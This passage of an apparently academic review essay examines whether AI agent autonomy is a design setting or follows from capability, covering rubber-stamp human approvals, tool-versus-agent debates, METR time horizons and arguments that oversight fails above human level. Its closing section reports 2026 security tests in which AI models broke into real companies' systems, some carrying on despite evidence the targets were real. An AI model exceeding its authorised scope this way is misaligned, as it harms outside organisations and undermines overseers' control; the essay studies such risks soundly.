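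The mandate is separate from the ability to shut the agent down. A company might run the agent on its servers and be able to shut it down, while only the traveller can withdraw its authority to book. Ferreira therefore argues that the agent answers to whoever holds the mandate while one exists, and that responsibility falls on the owner when there is none.

This makes autonomy yes-or-no and independent of capability, since installing a better model does not cancel anyone's mandate. It may help in deciding who is answerable for an agent, although Ferreira offers it as theory and reports no empirical results. It does not help in deciding how closely to supervise an agent, because one that asks before every click and one that nobody has checked for a month both count as delegated.

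### Reading autonomy from the code

If autonomy is largely a setting, an inspector should be able to assess it without running the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, using ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source scaffold. Three researchers read the code and gave each application a low, middle or high score on five attributes. Two concerned impact: which actions the system could take and how well its environment contained them. Three concerned oversight: whether exchanges between agents had a limit, whether the agents consulted a person, and whether anyone could see what the agents were doing.

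In AutoGen, one parameter determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score on that attribute, and eight got the highest score for actions, usually because they could run arbitrary code.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They reached 0.65 on human involvement but only 0.30 on actions, partly because developers can add hard-to-trace tools of their own. This is modest support for the separate-scale view, because the researchers mostly agreed on how far each application involved a person without examining the language models. But ten applications is a small sample, and Safin and Balta would class two of the five attributes as agency.

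Cihon and colleagues also found that most applications kept AutoGen's default settings. In those cases, whoever wrote the scaffold in effect chose the level of autonomy, and the developer didn't change it.

### Approvers in name only

Inspecting an agent's code can confirm that it stops for approval, but not that anyone reads the request. If a user approves every request unread, an agent classified as level 4 runs at something close to level 5. Feng and colleagues raise this problem of "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for designers. It is the most serious objection to their scheme, because it suggests that users may not get the level of autonomy that designers set.

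There is now good evidence that this happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test, in which a research vendor working for Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one routine request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

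The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also announcing a product that replaces most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, independent work is consistent with this result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases the request gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

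*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval of an agent's actions may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust. A company that relaxed its controls because staff had approved the last thousand actions might be relying on approvals given without reading the requests.

The design of the request makes a large difference, though. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently do read some requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, and others that explain why an action is risky. Experienced users also seem to find their own way of supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports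 that they approve fewer single steps than newcomers but interrupt the agent more often. Someone who lets an agent run and steps in when something looks odd may have more control than someone who approves two hundred steps one by one.

Counting approval steps is therefore a poor way to measure autonomy. Anthropic's automated check reduces the user's involvement, which raises the agent's autonomy under the definition used by Feng and colleagues. But in the company's test, the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so reducing the user's involvement did not reduce control over the agent.

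This evidence shows a gap between the level a designer sets and the level at which the agent really operates. It doesn't show that autonomy depends on capability, since the inattentive testers would presumably have approved a dangerous command from a weak model as readily as from a strong one. Feng and colleagues can keep their definition, because it refers to how an agent is "designed to operate" and an inattentive user does not change the design. But under that definition, a level 4 certificate would guarantee only that the agent stops and asks for approval. To find out whether the approval step works, a certifying body would have to test the approvers too, perhaps by planting a few dangerous requests among the routine ones and counting how many they refuse.

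## Does greater capability bring autonomy with it?

An owner can remove the approval steps from a bad agent as easily as from a good one, but has much less reason to. So even if autonomy is a setting, better systems may end up with more of it because people keep raising the setting. Some researchers go further and argue that a sufficiently capable system would pursue goals whatever setting its owner chose. Both claims link autonomy to capability, but they need different evidence.

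### Capability that "unlocks" autonomy

The best-known account of the link between capability and autonomy is Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes a set of grades to replace arguments about whether a machine has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people at most tasks. It grades a system's performance against that of adults with the relevant skill, and separately grades its autonomy by how people and the AI share the work. It also predicts what capability would make each level of autonomy practical.

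| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example given in 2023 | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching on paper | None |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates dull parts of it | Grammar checker | Narrow system at the median |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarising documents | Narrow system at the 90th percentile, or general system at the level of an unskilled person |
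| 3. Collaborator | Both work as equals | Training against a chess program | Narrow system at the 90th percentile, or general system at the median |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and a person guides it | Protein-folding research | General system at the 90th percentile |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistant ("not yet unlocked") | General system at the 99th percentile or above |

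"Unlock" here means reaching the capability at which people could probably deploy and adopt an arrangement successfully. People can deploy it earlier and fail, as the owners in *Agents of Chaos* did. Reaching the capability also doesn't determine which arrangement people choose. Morris and colleagues describe the levels as "unlocked, but not determined by" progress in capability. A driving school, for example, would still want cars that learners have to steer, even if every car could drive itself.

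In 2023, Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to need a general system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults. This resembles the cap that Zheng and colleagues use at ExxonMobil, but that cap is a rule for reviewers, while this is a prediction that events can test. People now let coding agents run without approving their steps, although the models inside those agents still do badly at some kinds of research. Morris and colleagues account for such cases by saying that general systems have uneven abilities and can be given more autonomy on the tasks they do best. That is plausible for coding, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, because any agent's early success can be explained as a local strength.

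Their definition of the top level also makes the prediction harder to refute, because it partly builds high capability into full autonomy. They count an AI as fully autonomous only if it does what people want without constant oversight and can tell when it should consult them. An agent that runs unsupervised and deletes the wrong files would not qualify.

### A scale that ends in general intelligence

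Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, tie the two together more tightly. Their scale, part of a method for assessing the risk of accidents, has four levels of autonomy:

- Level 0 covers simple controllers and fixed rules.
- Level 1 covers systems that turn inputs into outputs, such as image classifiers and the early language model GPT-2.
- Level 2 covers agents that have goals and interact repeatedly with an environment, such as game-playing programs.
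- Level 3 covers agents that act on "intrinsic motivation", and the examples are humans and AGI.

Williams and Yampolskiy reason that level 3, the highest level of autonomy, requires a high degree of intelligence, so any system that reaches it counts as an AGI. This makes intelligence necessary for level 3 but not sufficient. However, by listing AGI as an example of level 3, they also assume that an AGI would have motives of its own. Morris and colleagues don't assume this, since they think people might build an AGI and choose not to let it run autonomously.

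Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "autonomy". Level 3 refers to autonomy in choosing goals, while the top level of the DeepMind scheme refers to autonomy in carrying out tasks. An AGI that worked unsupervised for months on whatever people assigned it would reach the top of the DeepMind scale but only level 2 here. At the low end, Williams and Yampolskiy give a robot vacuum cleaner level 0, while Bent rated one higher because it cleans unsupervised.

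The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for current products. A developer can take this step by putting the same model in a scaffold, so capability does not determine it.

### Can a very capable system remain a tool?

The dispute over whether capable systems must become agents is older than language models. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he objected that the institute had neglected a safer way to build such a system. He argued that an AGI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

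Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one of program design. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then displays the result, with an explanation and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky thought they could do so in most or all existing software and expected AGI to work the same way by default.

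Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, took a similar position two years later. In an essay quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He said an AI would no more start acting for its own purposes than a calculator would start making its own calculations. In a later lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), he called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal notions". His examples were AlphaGo, which plays Go brilliantly but cannot decide to play another game, and a computer virus, which has no intelligence but can copy itself between machines and do enormous damage.

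These examples show that a system can have intelligence without autonomy, or autonomy without intelligence, which is all that calling the two "orthogonal" strictly requires. But Etzioni uses autonomy in a different sense in each example. He says AlphaGo lacks autonomy because it cannot choose its own purpose, yet he says the virus has autonomy because it spreads without help, even though its author chose its purpose. If operational autonomy is the test in both cases, AlphaGo has a fair amount, since it plays a whole game unaided. The examples also date from a period when AI systems were weak or narrow. In 2014, Etzioni could point out that no program could pass a science test for ten-year-olds. That is no longer true, so the separation he described now has to hold for far more capable systems.

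The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote the main reply to Karnofsky, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen makes an economic argument, that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful, and a technical one, that agents will also be more intelligent. The economic argument could be right even if the technical one is wrong, so it is best to judge them separately.

### The economic argument

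People usually want a result more than advice on how to get it. Google Maps users want to arrive, and traders want to profit. A tool leaves the last step to a person, who becomes the slowest part of the process as the tool improves.

Branwen supports this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person's work takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

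$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Suppose a report takes ten hours, nine for the machine to write it and one for a person to check it. Removing the checker saves 10% of the time. A new model then does the nine hours of work in one. The report now takes two hours, and removing the checker saves half. The checker works exactly as before, but the better model has made that hour much more expensive in relative terms. Here capability raises the pressure for autonomy without changing anything about the machine's motives.

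Experience in chess fits the argument. When people first played with computers as partners, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, the human partner mostly picked among moves the machine suggested. By around 2007, Branwen reports, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. It is hard to justify keeping a person involved who adds errors as well as delay.

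Ordinary office automation follows the same pattern. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described first writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once they answer it reliably. The public body in Safin and Balta's example did the same when it let its document classifier send emails without confirmation.

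However, Amdahl's law covers only time. An owner also has to consider the mistakes a checker would have caught, which can still be too harmful to accept even when the system is more capable. That is why ExxonMobil's well-equipment system still only gives advice. Google Maps has remained a tool for two decades, even though its parent company also runs driverless taxis through Waymo. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can delay the move to autonomy, but expects the pressure for it to remain.

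The economic argument therefore implies that autonomy will arrive first where speed matters and mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, not that every capable system will become an agent. Human approvers performed poorly in Anthropic's experiment, which strengthens the argument somewhat, because an owner who removes them gives up less safety than their formal role suggests.

### The technical argument

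Branwen argues on technical grounds that the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. An agent can always choose just to answer questions, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it can do better where actions help.

Branwen mostly has in mind actions that help a system think or learn. A neural network can choose which part of an image to examine closely, and a training program can choose which examples to learn from next. A medical trial that adapts to early results can often reach an answer with fewer patients than one with a fixed design. In each case, a system that makes choices learns more from the same resources than one that processes everything equally.

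That is good evidence that capable systems make many choices internally, but much weaker evidence that they will have operational autonomy. A chess engine chooses how to use its computing time when it decides which lines to examine more deeply, but its owner can still choose to use it only for advice. The argument is stronger for choices about actions outside the system, such as running an experiment or searching the web. A tool that has to ask a person to run every experiment will learn more slowly, so an owner who wants the best answers will feel some pressure to let it run experiments without asking. But this pressure works through the owner's decision, which makes this a form of the economic argument.

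A stronger version of the argument is that capability itself produces goal pursuit. On this view, a tool good enough to plan a complicated project must contain a planner, which might discover that acquiring resources or avoiding interference helps with almost any project. Its recommendations could then serve goals nobody asked for. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay imagined people unknowingly handing over control by following a plan too complicated for them to understand. Their obedience would have the same effect as giving the tool permission to act.

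Branwen considered this danger mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, proved good at imitating agents. Its developers had trained it only to predict text. But people write much of that text while pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it well can produce what a person with a goal would write next. This explains why developers could later turn language models into agents by adding a scaffold, but it does not show that the models had goals of their own before anyone asked for them.

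The agents in *Agents of Chaos* kept asking for instructions even though they were free to act. This is evidence against the simple claim that capability automatically produces independent goal pursuit, because if it did, the agents should have needed less encouragement. But there were only six agents, and newer models have since surpassed the ones they ran on.

Language models have also complicated Karnofsky's separation between calculating and acting. It still works for a single step, because the scaffold can hold any request until a person approves it. But a coding agent chooses each step based on the last result instead of calculating one best plan. To keep it a tool, a person must carry out or approve every step, perhaps hundreds in an afternoon. The separation remains possible, but it takes more work as tasks grow longer, and the evidence on careless approval suggests it also protects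 people less.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed recent attempt to keep a highly capable system from becoming an agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with Michael Cohen and other colleagues, proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and want to keep the intelligence while removing the goals and restricting the means.

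The design has two main parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit the data equally well, the answer should reflect the uncertainty between them. The system is supposed to explain the world, including the people in it, without trying to please them or change anything.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI for scientific research and as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. The guardrail is a concession to the economic argument, because it is needed only if people keep building agents. Scientist AI directly challenges the technical argument, which holds that capability brings goal pursuit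 with it. A system that matched the best agents at understanding the world but showed no sign of pursuing goals would refute that claim.

However, the 2025 paper is a research plan and does not report a working system at that level. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Until someone builds a strong version, Branwen's point about learning remains a serious difficulty. A Scientist AI can recommend an informative experiment but must wait for people to run it, while a competitor's agent may already be running the next one.

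### What METR's time horizons measure

If capability brings autonomy with it, the two should at least rise together. The most widely cited measure of agents' capability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR published its latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

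A "working week" sounds like a period of independence, but it describes the difficulty of the task. METR asks skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

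Here *t* is the time people need to complete the task, and *a* and *b* describe the agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half, which occurs when log *t* = *a*/*b*. A better agent has a longer horizon because it succeeds at tasks that take people longer.

The equation does not include the AI's working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The equation also does not include whether the agent has permission to act. METR places every agent in a test environment and lets it work up to a limit on time and computation, so the horizon shows what the agent can do when nobody intervenes. A bank could run a model with a one-week horizon and still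 require approval for every action.

The figures are also imprecise. Before the November update, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis handled human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

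A long horizon on these tasks does not imply equal skill elsewhere. METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The November assessment added tasks that require judgment, including designing new tests for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, though the newest models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar." An owner who relied on the time horizon alone might grant too much autonomy for work that requires judgment.

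### How much autonomy people actually grant

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is the most detailed study so far of how much autonomy people grant agents. It is based largely on usage records from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work between human turns lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

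These 45 minutes are the agent's working time, whereas a time horizon of several hours refers to how long a person would take to do the same task. Since agents work several times faster, 45 minutes of uninterrupted work might complete a task that would take someone most of a day. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that users were wasting most of the agent's ability.

Capability and granted autonomy both rose over this period, which fits the economic argument, but the details suggest that capability was not the only cause. Runs lengthened fairly smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, whereas they should have jumped with each release if better models were the main reason. Anthropic also concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The difference between new and experienced users points to familiarity as another cause, since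 people can learn to trust an agent while the model stays the same. Some of that difference may be selection, though, because people who dislike working with an agent tend to stop before they become experienced.

AI can be highly capable without being very autonomous. In October 2026, Google DeepMind disclosed that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Only about 12% of changes went through without human help, so the share of code written by AI would greatly overstate its autonomy.

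The 88% figure does not show why people were involved. The models may have been unable to finish the work, or the company's rules may have required an engineer to take part. An engineer who rewrote half of a change and one who typed a sentence of guidance would both count. A single figure also can't show whether human involvement was falling as the models improved.

Other causes could raise capability and autonomy at the same time. Developers now train models on long tasks that involve tools, which makes them both more capable and better suited to working alone. Companies also change their products. When Anthropic made automatic checking the default in Claude Code, users who changed nothing got an agent that consulted them less often. A chart of the two trends would look much the same whether better models led people to supervise less or companies redesigned the software.

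To separate some of these causes, a company could give similar users different models behind the same interface, without telling them which model they had, and record how often they approved the agent's actions, interrupted it or took over. If users gave the stronger model more freedom, capability would be part of the explanation. That result would only be about operational autonomy, because a user who stops checking an agent's work has not given it goals of its own.

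## Does autonomy become something different at or above human level?

An approval step controls an agent only while the person approving can tell a good action from a bad one. Supporters of the threshold view argue that a capable enough system removes this ability, and with it the control, without anyone changing a setting. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An owner can limit what an agent does only if someone can judge whether its actions are acceptable.
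2. That judgement has to come from people.
3. People cannot judge the actions of an agent that is better at the work than they are.
4. So once an agent passes its overseers' level, their approval no longer restrains it, even if the scaffold still stops and asks.

Aguirre (2025) makes much the same argument in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Aguirre asks how people can control something that they can neither understand nor predict. If the argument is sound, owners could no longer choose how autonomous an agent is at that level. They could still label it as supervised, but the supervision would be a formality.

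The conclusion is slightly too strong, because an overseer who understands nothing can still refuse. Suppose an agent designs compounds for a drug company and none of the chemists can follow its reasons. They can reject every proposal, but they can't pick out the bad ones, so they have to trust the agent or do without it. A company that has paid for the agent will probably lean towards trusting it. The argument therefore needs some of the economic pressure that Branwen described, as well as a gap in ability.

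### Limits that need no judge

Many limits work without anyone assessing individual actions. A prepaid card with £200 on it stops an AI travel agent from spending £201, however good its reasons. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) say people often confuse oversight with control, and they use "control" for measures that work beforehand or in real time. The card is a control in this sense, and so is a minimal risk state, a safe condition engineers design a system to fall back on when something goes wrong. The University of York gives the example of a driverless car that slows down and pulls over. Such a state is harder to design for a ship, which may have to keep running for days to reach port.

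Aguirre proposes limits of this kind himself. AI chips could require a new licence after a set amount of computation, so withholding the licence would switch the model off. He also wants autonomous systems to carry guarantees, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the program down. When he wrote his essay, such proofs were possible only for quite short programs and simple properties.

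Some limits on an agent work without anyone judging its actions. An owner needs either a competent judge or a barrier the agent can't get past. Barriers can also fail as agents improve, but that depends on the agent's skill at getting around them, which may have little to do with how its overall ability compares with people's. For example, a prepaid card stops limiting an agent's spending once the agent can get a second card.

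### Better than its overseers at what?

Superior skill makes oversight fail only when an agent's work gives it many ways to do harm. A top chess program makes moves that no person could predict but, as Aguirre says, it will not generally do anything except play chess. Nobody needs to judge its moves, because the worst it can do is lose a game.

Judging whether an action is acceptable can also be much easier than thinking of it. An accountant who could not have devised a tax scheme may still see that one of its steps is illegal. This kind of review helps less when the harm is delayed or comes from a combination of steps that each look harmless.

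Overseers can also lose track of an agent that is no more intelligent than they are. *Control Inversion*, a later essay by Aguirre, imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company. In the company's forty-hour week, the executive has 48 minutes to read reports, make decisions and find out what has gone wrong since the previous decisions. The executive could lose control even if the staff were no cleverer. Financial trading bots, which Aguirre lists as strongly autonomous, can already trade too fast for a person to approve each transaction.

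Wheeler describes a problem that arises below human level. Szegedy and colleagues took a neural network that had learned to recognise cars and altered a few details in pictures of cars, so slightly that people could see no difference, and the network classified the cars as something else. It was worse than a child at this task, yet nobody could have predicted its mistakes by looking at the pictures. Wheeler worries that such networks sometimes categorise things differently from people, which makes their decisions opaque whether or not they perform better than people.

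Approval can also fail because people aren't paying attention, as happened with the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Fatigue, speed and unfamiliarity all weaken oversight well before an agent surpasses its overseers, so the change seems gradual.

Human level is also hard to define. Aguirre doubts that it exists as a single point, because people differ enormously in any given skill and because intelligence has many dimensions, which may not rise together in a machine. In 2025 he judged AI far better than people at rapid arithmetic and worse at abstract reasoning. *Levels of AGI* accounts for the differences between people by using percentiles of skilled adults, but the oversight argument depends on who does the checking. Specialists at a teaching hospital might be able to check a diagnostic agent that the staff of a small rural clinic could not. The argument therefore gives a different threshold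 for each pairing of task and overseer. This is a good reason to test overseers on the work they will supervise, but it does not support a single threshold for all AI systems.

### Aguirre's triple intersection

Aguirre also treats autonomy as a spectrum, from passive tools that provide information to agents that act with little oversight. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he describes types of AI, including narrow, human-competitive and expert-competitive systems, as points along continuous spectra. Superintelligence is at the far end, and just below it is "full" AGI, which would perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He notes that no human meets that standard.

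Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Such a system would act with little help and do almost any kind of mental work very well. By contrast, a bot that bids in auctions has only autonomy, a small language model has only generality, and AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre considers systems with one of the three properties the least troublesome and systems with two riskier but manageable with effort. He argues that systems with all three pose the most acute dangers.

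His proposed liability rules follow this pattern. In the United States, someone harmed by a product may have to show that a particular party was at fault, which Aguirre thinks will be very difficult with AI because the systems are opaque and many companies contribute to them. For a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable, he would make liability *strict*, so the victim would not have to prove carelessness. The law already applies strict liability to keeping wild animals and transporting explosives. Liability would also be *joint and several*, so every company responsible for the system would be liable and they would settle the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order dangerous work to stop.

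A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through a *safe harbour* if it convinced an agency or an accredited auditor that its system was weak, narrow, passive, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable. For systems that use little computation, credible estimates of that computation would be enough. In Aguirre's examples, a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability would count as weak, and a self-driving car would count as narrow and remain under existing vehicle regulation. He hopes the difference in liability would steer companies away from building full AGI until they can make it safe.

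An appendix applies the same three properties to regulation. It uses safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
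| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk and covers controllability, an off-switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
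| RT-4 | Any model above 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

RT-3 begins well below full AGI. A system has "strong" intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general system. Aguirre already counted OpenAI's o3 as strong. This expert-level threshold triggers the heaviest requirements only in combination with the other two properties.

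Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy covers a system that can carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight, or "can easily be made to". An owner who adds an approval step doesn't move the system to a lower tier, because Aguirre considers what the system could do if someone removed that step. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, hold that such a step helps to determine how autonomous an agent is.

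This is a problem for the middle of the table. Developers can now turn a capable general model into an agent by adding a scaffold, so few such models would count as passive. Aguirre partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. If so, the test mostly depends on generality and intelligence, and autonomy adds little to it. His possible remedies are models deliberately made bad at planning and "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do, which resemble Scientist AI.

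Counting properties can also put a system in too low a tier. Aguirre says an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

### *Control Inversion* and the case against controlling superintelligence

*Control Inversion* divides meaningful human control into five abilities: understanding the system, changing its goals, setting boundaries on its behaviour, overriding its decisions and shutting it down in an emergency. Aguirre gives three reasons to expect that people could not keep this level of control over a superintelligence.

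People might be unable to control a system above human level for three reasons. First, control sets them against the system, and they would be trying to outmanoeuvre something faster and more strategic than themselves. Second, even if the system wanted exactly what people want, it would be too fast and complex for them to direct in any meaningful way, like a loyal staff working under a much slower chief executive. Third, the companies and countries building it have competitive reasons to delegate decisions and neglect controls.

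Not all of these reasons require a superhuman machine. Competition can weaken controls on ordinary agents, and an agent of any intelligence can act too fast for a supervisor to keep up. Only the contest of strategy clearly requires a system better than people, and there Aguirre has in mind one that is far better. The essay therefore gives little support to the idea that autonomy changes in kind at human level. Aguirre also allows that engineers might in theory keep control of a superintelligence by building it from formally verified parts and expanding its abilities gradually, though he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

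*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a similar fear, that people building agents much more intelligent than themselves would be like chimpanzees building humans. But it allows for doubt about whether intelligence best explains people's control over other species. It also points out that people will control many aspects of how they build new agents and what powers they give them. Chimpanzees had no such control over humans, so this is a real advantage, though it lies mostly in what people do before the agent is running.

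### Does the argument assume that the system has its own goals?

If the four steps at the start hold, an agent can have more operational autonomy than its owner meant to give it. It doesn't follow that the agent will have goals its owner doesn't share, because none of the steps involves goals.

Aguirre sometimes moves from the failure of approval to the claim that AI will have its own goals. He calls an AI "sovereign" if its own goals and constraints mainly drive it, and says that autonomy and sovereignty tend to go together. He describes an obedient autonomous agent as "a concept in tension", though he adds in a note that such systems would be interesting and useful. In the essay's summary he goes further, saying that superhuman general-purpose AI would by its nature have goals exceeding our own. He may be right that some systems will form their own goals, but failure of approval is not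 evidence that they will.

Wheeler distinguishes a milder kind of autonomy, in which people hand over control in some domain such as driving, from full autonomy, in which an agent arrives at its own "life-plan" and revises it in the light of experience. He starts from the philosopher Margaret Boden's account, in which autonomy depends on how far experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than from a designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. Each is a matter of degree, so an agent has a position in what Wheeler calls "autonomy space". He thinks full autonomy also requires a life-plan.

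On Wheeler's account, goal autonomy does not require outperforming people, and human-level performance is not a milestone toward it. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without having any plan for its life, and in principle a system could revise its own plans while being mediocre at everything else.

Wheeler even suggests that goal autonomy could make the milder kind safer. A weapon or a car that understood how its actions affect sentient beings, and could revise its plans accordingly, might avoid harm that a simpler machine would cause unknowingly. This depends on the agent having something like empathy for people, and Wheeler offers it only as speculation. Aguirre would presumably consider it reckless.

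The threshold argument does not require goal autonomy, because an agent that pursues an assigned goal too single-mindedly can also do serious harm, as several did in 2026.

### The testing incidents of 2026

AI companies test how well their models can attack computer systems, usually by asking them to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into the systems of real outside organisations during such tests. The models had been told to attack a system, so the question is whether they misread which systems they had permission to attack or knowingly went beyond that permission.

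Google's case looks like a mistake about the scope of the test. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, treating them as authorised targets, and had stopped after determining that they were real. The testing firm, Irregular, had mistakenly used a fictional name that matched a real internet domain, and some of its test environments had unintended internet access. Google did not consider this misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer wants. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was among the last of the labs to disclose such a lapse.

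Anthropic at first described its own cases in much the same way. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. The instructions told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic judged the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

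In a later assessment, which adds a fourth incident, Anthropic largely withdrew that judgement. It now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. The three models it studied closely behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
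- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. On most reruns, however, it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Making the evidence clearer changed its behaviour very little until the evidence was unambiguous.

The first of these models made a careless assumption about scope, while Mythos 5 is hard to describe as simply mistaken. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, which is a reason not to classify any of these cases too confidently.

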